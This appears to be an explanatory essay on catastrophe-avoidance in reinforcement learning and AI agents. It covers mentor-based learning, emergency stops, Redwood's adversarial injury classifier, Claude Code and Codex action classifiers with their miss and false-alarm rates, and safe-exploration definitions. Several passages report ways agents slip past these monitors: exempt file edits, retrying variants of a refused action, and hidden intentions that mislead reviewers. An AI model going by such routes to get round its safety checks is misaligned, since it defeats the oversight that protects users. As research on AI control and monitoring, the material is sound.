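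In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward in an MDP with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Their algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that has fallen into a trap can no longer count as successful.

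They compare this result with Kosoy's theory of agents that delegate decisions to an adviser, which makes different demands.

| | What the agent achieves in the long run | What the mentor must do | How the agent judges new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Follow a fixed rule from a class that the agent knows | By distance from situations it has asked about |
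| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Nearly the mentor's average reward | Also act from a learnable class of rules | By distance from situations it has asked about |
| Kosoy | Nearly the best possible reward | Take only safe actions, and the best one at least occasionally | By updating beliefs over a finite list of possible environments |

Kosoy's agent can therefore outperform its mentor. But the number of states has to be finite, so that with enough time the agent could ask about every one, and someone has to list the possible environments. Cohen and Hutter (2020) also combine a mentor with beliefs about possible environments. Plaut and colleagues note that work of this kind mostly guarantees only safety. Where it guarantees reward, it compares the agent with the best policy starting from whatever state the agent has reached.

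The agent takes longer to become independent when describing a situation takes more numbers, or dimensions. In the 2025 result, the total loss over T steps can grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions. With one dimension, ignoring constants, the average loss after a million steps is at most about 3% of the reward at stake. With ten dimensions the bound is 53%, and it takes 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1%. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a real robot, though the agent could do far better in practice than this worst case.

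Black ice violates the similarity assumption unless the agent's description of a situation includes a feature, such as tyre grip, that distinguishes black ice from a wet road. The assumption is the mathematical form of Saunders and colleagues' condition that new catastrophes must not look familiar.

The proofs also assume the agent can wait for the mentor's answer before it acts. They include no reaction time and no limit on how many questions one person can answer in an hour.

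### Forbidding everything unfamiliar

An agent can also stay out of unfamiliar states without asking for help. In 2019, Ainsworth and colleagues studied emergency stops, which end an episode, with no further reward, as soon as the agent leaves a set of states that an expert visits. A person can trigger the stop, or a program can do so using recordings of the expert. The program needs only the states the expert visited, not the actions they took, so it could learn from video.

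Forbidding states can cost the agent reward, and the researchers prove a limit on this cost. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and let h(s) be the probability that the expert visits state s during an episode. The best policy that stays inside the allowed set earns at most

H × (the sum of h(s) over all forbidden states)

less than the expert. If an episode lasts 100 steps and the sum is 0.02, the agent loses at most 2 points out of a possible 100. Forbidding states that the expert never visits costs nothing compared with the expert. It can still cost a lot compared with the best possible policy, since the agent can never find a shortcut that the expert didn't know.

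The experiments used a grid in which the agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes. Forbidding the half of the squares that the expert was least likely to visit barely changed the final reward, and the agent learned much faster. Forbidding too many removed squares that it needed to reach the goal. Imperfect experts worked almost as well as good ones, and ten recorded episodes were enough to make a good choice of squares to forbid. The paper's formula requires far more recordings, about 74,000 episodes for a grid of 16 squares, to be 95% sure that errors in estimating the expert's visits reduce the total reward by at most a tenth.

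In a simulated running task, agents without emergency stops often flipped onto their backs and scooted along. Emergency stops prevented this habit, and agents trained with them ended up running faster. Forbidding unfamiliar states can therefore improve performance when much of what an agent could try is useless.

But these experiments measured reward and learning speed, not catastrophes. The agent leaves the set many times before it learns to stay inside, and each stop comes only after it has left. To prevent harm, the edge of the set must lie outside the backward reachable tube. Stopping must also be safe, which it isn't for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. In the running task, the limits came from the best of several policies that the researchers had first trained without any stops. A real robot would have had accidents during that first training, before the limits existed.

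The agent's caution limits what it can do when the task changes. In the maze experiment from *When to Ask for Help*, the classifier ended up marking everything except the path to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. The researchers considered this an advantage because the agent wasted less time exploring. But if the goal moved, the agent would avoid places it now had to cross.

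Ainsworth and colleagues suggest training inside the small set first, then continuing in the full environment or gradually enlarging the set. This recovers the lost ability, but without a mentor the agent would again have to learn by trial and error which new states are deadly. With a mentor, it could ask for help at the edge of the set instead of stopping, and each answer would add to the states it knows. The agent would then need human answers to gain abilities. Where a good expert already exists and the task stays the same, forbidding unfamiliar states takes less human labour, and the agent loses little.

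## How do learned catastrophe judgments fare in language models and AI agents?

Forbidding everything unfamiliar is impractical for a system that works with language, because almost every text it processes is new. A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is what it writes next. When the model controls a computer, its action may also be a command that deletes files or sends an email. A classifier can check each action before it takes effect, as the blocker did in Atari games. But a fixed replacement like "move up" would not work for a sentence or a command, so the system needs another way to choose one.

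### Filtering injuries out of stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this with fiction at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because ordinary people can easily recognise them. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and the fourth sentence either introduced it or revealed that it was worse than it had seemed.

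The researchers trained a classifier on 166,210 examples labelled by more than 100 people, treating every "unsure" label as an injury. A language model then wrote a fourth sentence, and the classifier scored it. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and the model wrote another, up to 100 times.

Discarding a sentence harms no one, so the researchers were very cautious and rejected every sentence with a score above about 0.2%. The filter wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers who compared filtered and unfiltered text preferred the filtered version about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

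In a test on 100,033 new examples, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. The researchers estimated that the whole system would let through about three injuries in every 100,000 sentences it accepted, with a 95% interval of zero to seven. They suspected that the real uncertainty was larger.

### What adversarial training changed

Those figures are for ordinary stories. The story-writing model never learned from the classifier, so training did not push it towards the classifier's mistakes, as reward had pushed the Road Runner agent. Ziegler and colleagues instead paid contractors to find the mistakes. The contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier would accept, and the researchers added these to the training data and retrained the classifier, a basic form of adversarial training.

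The examples came from three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then helped produce 12,514 paraphrases. For the last 4,904 examples, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements.

| | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | False alarms | Time to find a new miss with the tool | Time without the tool |
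|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 2 | 24.5% | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The ordinary test could not detect whether the extra training helped, because two misses leave almost no room for improvement. After the training, the contractors needed twice as long to find a new miss, but still less than half an hour. The misses also became less blatant. Before the training, the worst one in a small sample implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst one afterwards only hinted that someone's father had died.

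That comparison depends on the contractors' skill. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers with different tricks, they found examples with direct injuries that the classifiers missed. Adversarial training protected the classifier best against the kind of attack it had seen in training.

The labels also became less reliable as the examples got harder. Two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary examples and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Some of the remaining "misses" are therefore cases where people disagree about what counts as an injury, and more labels would not settle them.

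According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, the researchers originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but they did not achieve this. Ziegler and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the small classifier's limited understanding. They expect a larger model to do much better, but not to change the overall picture.

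### From sentences to commands

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which are language models that write and run software on a user's computer. They act through tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, and can ask the user for permission before risky steps. In 2026, both companies introduced a mode in which a second model decides whether to allow those steps. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates Anthropic's version to 24 March.

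Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides which of an agent's actions to block. The classifier is a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that follows written instructions. More than twenty rules list what to block, including irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off security monitoring. The classifier then checks a list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the step. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it into a bad decision.

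The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check, biased towards blocking, on each step. If the check flags a step, the classifier evaluates it again with longer reasoning.

OpenAI's version has a narrower scope. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate model reviews only the steps that would leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 steps from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed a review, and the reviewer refused seven. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the reviewer's main targets, such as leaking private data and searching for passwords, and links to the full written policy.

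Both systems return the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's example, the agent found a safer way in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three. The safer alternative therefore comes from the same agent that proposed the dangerous action.

Anthropic returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. At the injury filter's false-alarm rate of about 25%, an agent would reach twenty refusals after about 80 harmless steps. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 steps. A coding agent therefore can't use the threshold that made the injury filter reliable.

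Retrying also gives a dangerous action more chances to get through. If an agent proposed three equally dangerous versions of an action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would pass 43% of the time. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a refusal, and OpenAI stops a session after repeated refusals.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

The developers measured misses mostly on invented cases, since real dangerous actions are rare. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Anthropic's classifier in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their results here come from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

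| Classifier and tester | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quick check, tested by Anthropic | 6.6% of 52 real cases, 1.8% of 1,000 invented data leaks | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic's full system, tested by Anthropic | 17% of the real cases, 5.7% of the invented leaks | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, tested by OpenAI | 9.7% of invented cases of overstepping the user's request | 0.9% of real actions that users had approved |
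| Anthropic's full system, tested by Ji and colleagues | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let an agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change made the results worse overall.

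Ji and colleagues deliberately made this problem hard. Their 128 prompts varied in how clearly the user expressed the request, how many things an action could affect and how risky it was. Their 81% figure therefore applies to ambiguous requests, not everyday work. The model Claude Opus judged the actions, and people verified its judgments.

Of the 253 actions in this test, 93 were file edits that never reached the classifier. Anthropic allows edits inside the project folder because a user can review them through version control. But the agent sometimes used an edit to do something the classifier might have blocked as a command. This exemption explains only part of the failure, because even if all 93 edits were unsafe, the system missed 22 of the other 49 unsafe actions (45%).

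Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers also misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving actions. They add that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or cause harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

### Labels or written rules?

The injury classifier learned from labels, while the two companies give a general model written rules. The labels were also based on a written definition, but they recorded how people applied it to thousands of awkward cases. Changing the definition would have required new labels, whereas a company can change a rule by editing a sentence.

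A classifier trained on labels can fail badly on inputs unlike its training data. *Parallax* (2026) tested a classifier, trained to spot malicious instructions in text, on an agent's file changes, emails and web requests. The classifier blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, each with 100% confidence.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how well general models apply written rules to actions they have no training labels for. His company, Agent Approve, sells a tool of this kind. He used 2,643 invented tool calls and 28 rules, such as a ban on permanent deletion.

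With one-sentence rules, the eight best models caught 85–90% of violations but interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. Beno then added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, and all 23 models in the comparison caught more violations. Jev 1.14 went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

The strongest models needed a statement of where the rule stops, and they did more than match words in the examples. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions, the share of violations these models caught changed by at most half a percentage point. Three strong models also did about as well when he wrote the same boundaries as prose.

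The fuller rules also helped 22 of the 23 models on 16 new kinds of scenario. Five strong models missed about 3–6% of violations in these scenarios, compared with less than 2% in the main test. The new set had only 320 cases, so they may have been harder. AI models wrote and labelled all the cases by following a rulebook, so the scores measure agreement with that rulebook and not with people. Beno also notes that other researchers have found trained classifiers can do better where labels for the task exist.

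Written rules are therefore better at covering actions nobody has labelled, provided somebody has thought of that kind of action. A model can recognise a deletion in an unfamiliar command, but it can't make up for a mistake in the rules. The exemption for file edits is such a mistake, and it has the same effect every time, like an overseer who always misjudges the same move. A rule about authorisation covers more actions because it doesn't have to name the harm, but Anthropic's classifier most often went wrong when deciding what the user had authorised.

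Applying a rule also requires the facts that distinguish a harmless action from a disastrous one. Uploading code to a private project is routine, but the same command aimed at a public project may leak it. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

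A user's explicit request can override most of these rules, so they are not strict constraints. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a developer's exception can even override an organisation's block rule. For actions that must never happen, it recommends a separate list that blocks them before the classifier sees them. The actions on that list come closest to what Saunders and colleagues mean by catastrophes, but the list covers only what someone has written down.

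### Can users' approvals serve as labels?

When users answer a coding agent's permission prompt, they judge one action in one state, which is the kind of data that trained the Atari blocker. Users answer huge numbers of these prompts, but they approve almost all of the requests. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% when it described auto mode and 97% in August 2026. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users were careless.

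To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better.

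These results make an approval nearly useless as a label. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous, that users refuse 13.6% of those, and that they refuse 3% of all requests. After an approval, the chance that the action was dangerous falls only from 1% to 0.89%. A refusal is more informative because it raises the chance to 4.5%, but most refused actions would still be harmless. A blocker that perfectly imitated these users would let 86% of dangerous commands through. Collecting more labels per session would make the blocker worse, because people become less attentive as the session goes on.

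The same weakness affects OpenAI's measure of false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer agreed with 99.1% of users' approvals. But they also say that users approve commands without fully understanding them, and a reviewer that allowed everything would have scored 100%. Some of the 0.9% counted as false alarms may be dangerous actions that users approved without checking carefully.

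Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the kind of work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

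People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A user's decision on one plan may therefore be a better label than dozens of decisions on individual commands, although a user can reject a plan because it is clumsy as well as because it is dangerous.

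## How much of human values do the labels carry over?

A classifier trained on enough blocked paddle moves or refused commands can learn which actions people consider unacceptable. These records don't show how much worse one unacceptable action is than another, which acceptable actions people prefer, or why anyone objected.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose an overseer stops a delivery robot from scraping a parked car, and later stops it from knocking over a child. Both actions get the same "no" label. If the robot receives the same fixed penalty for every blocked action, it can't learn that the child matters more. Waiting for a pedestrian and squeezing past them are both labeled as allowed, so if people prefer the robot to wait, it has to learn that from its reward.

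Ten outcomes can be put in order in about 3.6 million ways, so a complete ranking can hold up to 21.8 bits of information, while ten yes-or-no labels hold at most 10. But a ranking doesn't show which outcomes are unacceptable. Ten pleasant meals and ten fatal accidents can both be ranked from best to worst, and only yes-or-no labels show that all the accidents are unacceptable.

The reason for an objection matters most when the agent meets a new case. An overseer might stop a robot from driving through a puddle because the water could ruin its motor, or because the robot would splash someone. If the concern is the motor, the robot should avoid deep puddles even on an empty street, but if the concern is splashing, it can drive through any puddle when nobody is near. Saunders and colleagues suggest adding explanations to labels, which would supply the reason. Their records of blocked actions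 already include the safe action the overseer chose instead, which gives a slight hint of the reason. In Pong, however, that action was always "up", so it added no information.

### A ceiling from Pong

The Pong labels allow a rough estimate of how much information a blocker can get from its overseer. The overseer judged about 166 observations for every catastrophe and collected 120 catastrophes, which makes 19,920 labels. Let p be the share of labels that are positive, here 1/166. The average information in one label, in bits, is at most

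H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each label carries at most about 0.053 bits of information on average, because nearly all of them are "safe" and therefore easy to predict. The whole set holds at most about 1,060 bits, or 132 bytes, which is enough to store one sentence of plain text.

The true figure must be lower, since successive frames look alike and get the same label. Specifying the rule takes far less information. The blocker's input image had 105 rows of pixels, so choosing the row where the forbidden zone begins takes less than 7 bits. Pong therefore had many more labels than its rule required, which is one reason such a small network could learn it.

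Watching for longer would have added little information for the extra work. The trained agent attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 catastrophic examples would take 12 million labels. Those labels would hold at most about 2,170 bits, so 600 times the work would roughly double the maximum information. Equal numbers of safe and catastrophic examples would be much more efficient, because each label could then hold up to one bit.

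The ceiling applies only to what the labels add, and a classifier can also draw on earlier training. The Atari blocker started from scratch, so everything it learned about danger had to come from those 1,060 bits and the frames they were attached to. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about what people consider harmful, so the labels only have to identify the right concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a few hundred labels could be enough if the model has already learned the concept the overseer means.

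### How much does a judge need to know about people?

Some people think that recognising a catastrophe requires knowledge of human values in general. The best argument for this is that the same physical event can be a disaster in one case and helpful in another. A surgeon and an attacker both cut into a body, and a demolition crew and a careless crane driver both bring down a wall. These cases differ in consent and purpose, which a list of dangerous movements would leave out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites arguments from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics that human values are complex. Some cases also depend on questions that people haven't settled. If a program could run simulated minds, whether switching them off was a catastrophe would depend on whether they were conscious and whether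 their lives mattered.

The opposing view is that a judge needs only a small part of human values, and that nearly everyone shares it. People who disagree about religion, politics and how to live still agree that a car must not hit a pedestrian. The labels don't have to convey anything else, because the agent can learn the rest from its reward. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes this division from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It describes acceptable behaviour in such a way that people can be content with a system that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The judge doesn't need to find the exact boundary either, because a classifier can block every doubtful case where blocking does little harm to performance, as the injury filter did.

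The evidence from coding agents partly supports both views. Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes about what the user had agreed to, and fewer about what was dangerous. Current language models know much about what is harmful, and this seems easier to learn than what a particular person has agreed to. An agent that has to get work done also can't block every doubtful case.

People also agree most on ordinary examples, as the injury labels showed, and an agent that gains from entering catastrophic states will tend to look for the cases that are hard to judge. The values people share are therefore a good basis for preventing familiar physical accidents, but they become less adequate as an agent gets more ways to act and more reason to search for exceptions.

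Labels on single actions can also fail when the judge's values are perfect. *Low stakes alignment* imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand what it was doing, because an overseer who judged each step separately would find nothing to block.

### Can safety be defined without human values?

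A definition of safety that left out human values would make this dispute unnecessary. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. For example, a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter at first stays low enough that switching it off would land it safely. A skier similarly avoids valleys that have no lift.

An agent starts in a home state s₀ and explores by following a policy π_o until someone recalls it at some time T. The policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r that takes the agent from wherever it is at time T back to s₀ with probability at least δ. For the helicopter, this means being able to land safely with that probability whenever the experiment ends. The probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics.

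In one of their examples, the agent knows that one of two routes leads back, but not which one. If the wrong route is a dead end, the agent's chance of getting home is only one half, even though it could get back in either possible world if it knew which one it was in. Safety in this sense depends on what the agent knows as well as on the world.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that no list of safe states and actions can express their definition of safety. In a small example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no way out. An overseer who had to label that first action safe or unsafe would be wrong about one of them.

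The same problem arises when risk builds up. Suppose a robot falls off a ledge on 1% of crossings and can otherwise always get home. At δ = 0.8, 22 crossings are acceptable and 23 are not. Every crossing looks the same, so a blocker that uses only the current state and action has to allow all of them or none. A limit on total risk, like the limits on total cost that Lindner and colleagues learn from demonstrations, can allow 22 crossings and block the 23rd.

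Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. This condition guarantees safety but may rule out some safe exploration. In their experiments, which included a simulation of Martian terrain, their agent explored better than agents using classical methods.

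Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward instead. They call a transition fatal if its immediate reward is below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that the agent avoids fatal transitions, so the set of supercritical states is much like a backward reachable tube.

They tested this on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high power the combustion chamber can start to hum strongly enough to damage the turbine. With f for fuel and h for humming after each step, the reward is

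r = 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²

and the threshold is −1. The agent explored a large part of the possible states without a fatal transition, and the data it collected were enough to find a policy that earned the best possible average reward of 1.166.

The designers put values into this definition through the formula, although it appears to leave them out. Humming of 8 counts as fatal at a fuel level of 0.5, where the reward is −1.5. At a fuel level of 0.95, the same humming gives a reward of about 1.2 and counts as perfectly safe, because the formula lets extra power make up for it. That is correct if the owner will accept more wear for more output, but wrong if humming of 8 cracks the chamber at any power, since a ruined turbine would then count as safe.

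### Permanent but harmless, terrible but reversible

Two examples test these definitions. Burning a sheet of scrap paper is irreversible, but nobody minds. Locking a person in a storeroom overnight is terrible, even though the robot can undo the physical change by unlocking the door in the morning.

Whether the robot "can return" depends on what the state includes. If the state includes only the robot's position and battery charge, the robot can return after either act, so both count as safe. If the state includes the whole world, the prisoner's memory of the night prevents a return, as it should, but so do the ashes of the paper and the rubber that the robot's tyres left on the floor when it last moved.

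| Act | Return, if only the robot counts | Return, if the whole world counts | Reward threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning scrap paper | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the formula values the paper |
| Locking someone in overnight | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the formula includes the person |
| Driving across the room and back | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

A useful definition needs a state description that includes the person but leaves out the ashes and the tyre marks. Someone has to choose what to include based on what matters to people. The definition by return works best for a machine working alone, such as a rover on Mars, where the main thing to lose is the machine itself.

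*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two ideas. Its rover starts from places known to be safe, takes only actions already known to satisfy a safety constraint, and keeps the ability to return. A suitable constraint would rule out the night in the storeroom, even though the robot could get home afterwards. But a person still has to supply the constraint, and requiring the ability to return can still forbid harmless permanent changes.

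Irreversibility can still be a reason to stop and ask a person, who then decides whether the permanent change matters.

### When the overseer is wrong about the facts

Suppose an overseer in a laboratory stops a robot from opening a bottle because they mistakenly think the contents are toxic. The overseer values the lab workers' health, as most people would, but the recorded label is the same "no" they would give for a bottle of real poison. The blocker learns to stop the robot from opening either bottle. If a test later shows that the first bottle is harmless, the overseer will change their mind, but the frozen blocker will keep stopping the robot from opening it.

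The opposite mistake is worse. If the overseer thinks a toxic compound is harmless, the blocker learns to let it through.

Demonstrations can also carry over people's mistaken beliefs. An expert may avoid a bridge because they don't know that the lion there left years ago, and an algorithm that infers constraints from the expert's route will still treat the bridge as forbidden. Labels that people attach after the event depend less on their predictions, because they can see whether anyone fell ill, but a slow poison may not have shown any effects by then.

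Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, without further assumptions, an algorithm can't separate a person's values from their errors, however much behaviour it observes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, meaning what the person wants, and p is the planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

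For the overseer in the laboratory, at least four explanations fit every block that anyone could ever observe:

- They want the workers to stay healthy and sometimes get the chemistry wrong.
- They want nothing at all and block by fixed habit.
- They want precisely to block whatever they do block, and they do it perfectly.
- They want the workers to be poisoned, and they always choose the action that serves this wish worst.

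Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as a scientist normally would, doesn't reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The habit and the wish to block are among the simplest, because a short program can build them directly from the behaviour. The last explanation is the first one with two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner, so it's almost exactly as simple. Choosing the wrong one can lead to a large loss. Whatever an agent does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward consistent with everything it has observed.

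A blocker doesn't have to solve this problem, because it only has to predict what the overseer would block, and the overseer's behaviour is enough for that. But it copies the overseer's mistakes along with their values, and has no basis for correcting the mistakes.

Their claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the others is also open to question. They call it a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments, such as the amount of detail needed to describe human biases. But a long explanation can still be the shortest way to produce some behaviour, if the behaviour is just as complicated. That would rule out the fixed habit and the wish to block, but it would hardly help against the reversed explanation, which differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs.

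Asking the overseer also requires assumptions, because what people say about themselves is behaviour too, and interpreting it requires assuming that they are sincere and know their own minds. In a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't, unless somebody could also tell which parts were beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied only that he was about to publish a post on that question.

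Armstrong and Mindermann themselves answer that people must already make assumptions of this kind, since they judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. They call these normative assumptions, because nobody can derive them from observation alone. Training a blocker also involves a normative assumption, that a block means the overseer considers the action harmful. This modest assumption rules out the overseer who secretly wants people poisoned, but it doesn't distinguish the harmless bottle from the poisonous one.

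The testers Anthropic hired are a real example, since they refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They were surely getting tired rather than starting to prefer data loss, but we infer this from what we know about people, not from the record of approvals.

### When every option is forbidden

Sometimes the overseer would consider every available action unacceptable, including doing nothing, and the agent still has to choose one. For example, a car with failed brakes may have to hit either a wall or a cyclist.

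When the Road Runner blocker stopped an action, the agent received a penalty and had to pick again. The blocker never stopped the action with the lowest score, so that the agent always had at least one action left. In a forced choice, the agent therefore ended up with the action that the blocker rated least likely to be a catastrophe.

The score measures the blocker's confidence, not how bad the outcome is. Suppose the training data contain many collisions with walls and very few with cyclists. The blocker might then give the wall a score of 0.99 and the cyclist 0.90, and the rule would send the car into the cyclist. A more accurate blocker wouldn't solve this, because both scores would approach 1 and the difference between them would mean less and less.

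The turbine is easier because its designers' reward formula ranks outcomes, even when all of them are below the threshold. At a fuel level of 0.95 and humming of 6, all three possible actions lead to a fatal transition on the next step, although the current reward is 2.26, about twice the best long-run average. Reducing the fuel gives a reward of −1.27, and keeping or raising it gives −1.42. Hans and colleagues also describe how to learn a backup policy that maximises the lowest reward still to come, and this policy would reduce the fuel.

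In this scheme, the agent must start in a safe state and should avoid entering a supercritical one, which is better than choosing well once it is there. It can't always do so when there are other drivers, broken parts and bad weather. A blocker could learn which catastrophes are worse if overseers ranked them as well as labelling them. The overseers would then have to supply much more of their values, including judgments people disagree about, such as how to weigh one person's death against several people's injuries.

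In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2019) excludes forced choices by assuming that some policies never lead to a catastrophe, no matter what the environment does. Rohin Shah replied that this is a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment produces a catastrophe whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe.

The commenter rmoehn pointed out that Christiano's judge sees the agent's actions too, and should mark a case as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could be expected to handle. Shah answered that the aim is then to avoid only the catastrophes the agent could have foreseen, and that the post should have made this requirement explicit. The judge also has to decide what an agent can be held responsible for, which is a moral judgment as well as a factual one. In the example of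 the failed brakes, the judge would probably mark neither collision as catastrophic, so the agent would learn nothing about which is worse.

### Whose judgment, and what if people disagree?

Saunders and Sastry, who oversaw the Atari agents, had also helped decide what would count as a catastrophe. That makes sense for an experiment on whether a blocker can copy an overseer. But it means the overseers were enforcing their own rules with no one to disagree with them, although there was little to disagree about in Pong.

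Four researchers at Siemens wrote the turbine's formula and set the threshold. When an agent must be able to return to a home state, its designers choose that state and δ. All of these people may have chosen well, but someone affected by the machine, such as a neighbour of the power plant, might have chosen differently.

Disagreement is likely to be larger in less artificial tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence from psychology that people judge behaviour differently. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. Participants within one culture disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people report about their own values. These studies didn't ask people to label dangers, so they don't show how often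 overseers would disagree about a catastrophe, but they suggest that a label can depend on who gives it and how someone asks for it.

When overseers disagree about an action, the blocker's threshold determines how many of them must object for it to be blocked, even if no one chose the threshold for that purpose. Suppose 30% of overseers would block a certain action, and each training example gets its label from one of them. A well-trained network will give that action a score of about 0.3. If the blocker stops everything above 0.5, the action goes through because most overseers would allow it. If the threshold is 0.05, the blocker stops any action that more than 5% of overseers would block. The very low starting threshold that Saunders and colleagues recommend therefore lets a small minority of overseers block an action.

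If each of 20 overseers independently objects to 1% of harmless actions, giving each of them a veto blocks 18% of harmless actions. Majority rule blocks fewer, but it ignores a minority who may be the only people who know about a danger or the only ones exposed to it.

A score of 0.3 can mean that 30% of people have a lasting objection, that everyone would agree if they looked more closely, or that the network was trained on too few actions of this kind. In the first case, someone has to decide whose view counts. Better information for the overseers would help in the second case, and more labels would help in the third. Keeping each person's labels separate would at least reveal the disagreement, which a single label for each action hides.

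### Does avoiding catastrophes need its own training?

A sufficiently capable agent that already understood what people care about might not need catastrophe labels. This possibility came up in the discussion of Christiano's post, which he wrote in 2016 and republished in 2019.

He proposes to train an agent on an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 for each episode and on the verdicts of a judge, who can look at a complete record of observations and actions and mark it as catastrophic or not. The judge can assess imaginary episodes as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world. During a real episode there is no time to consult the judge, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure. The aim is to do about as well as the best available policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

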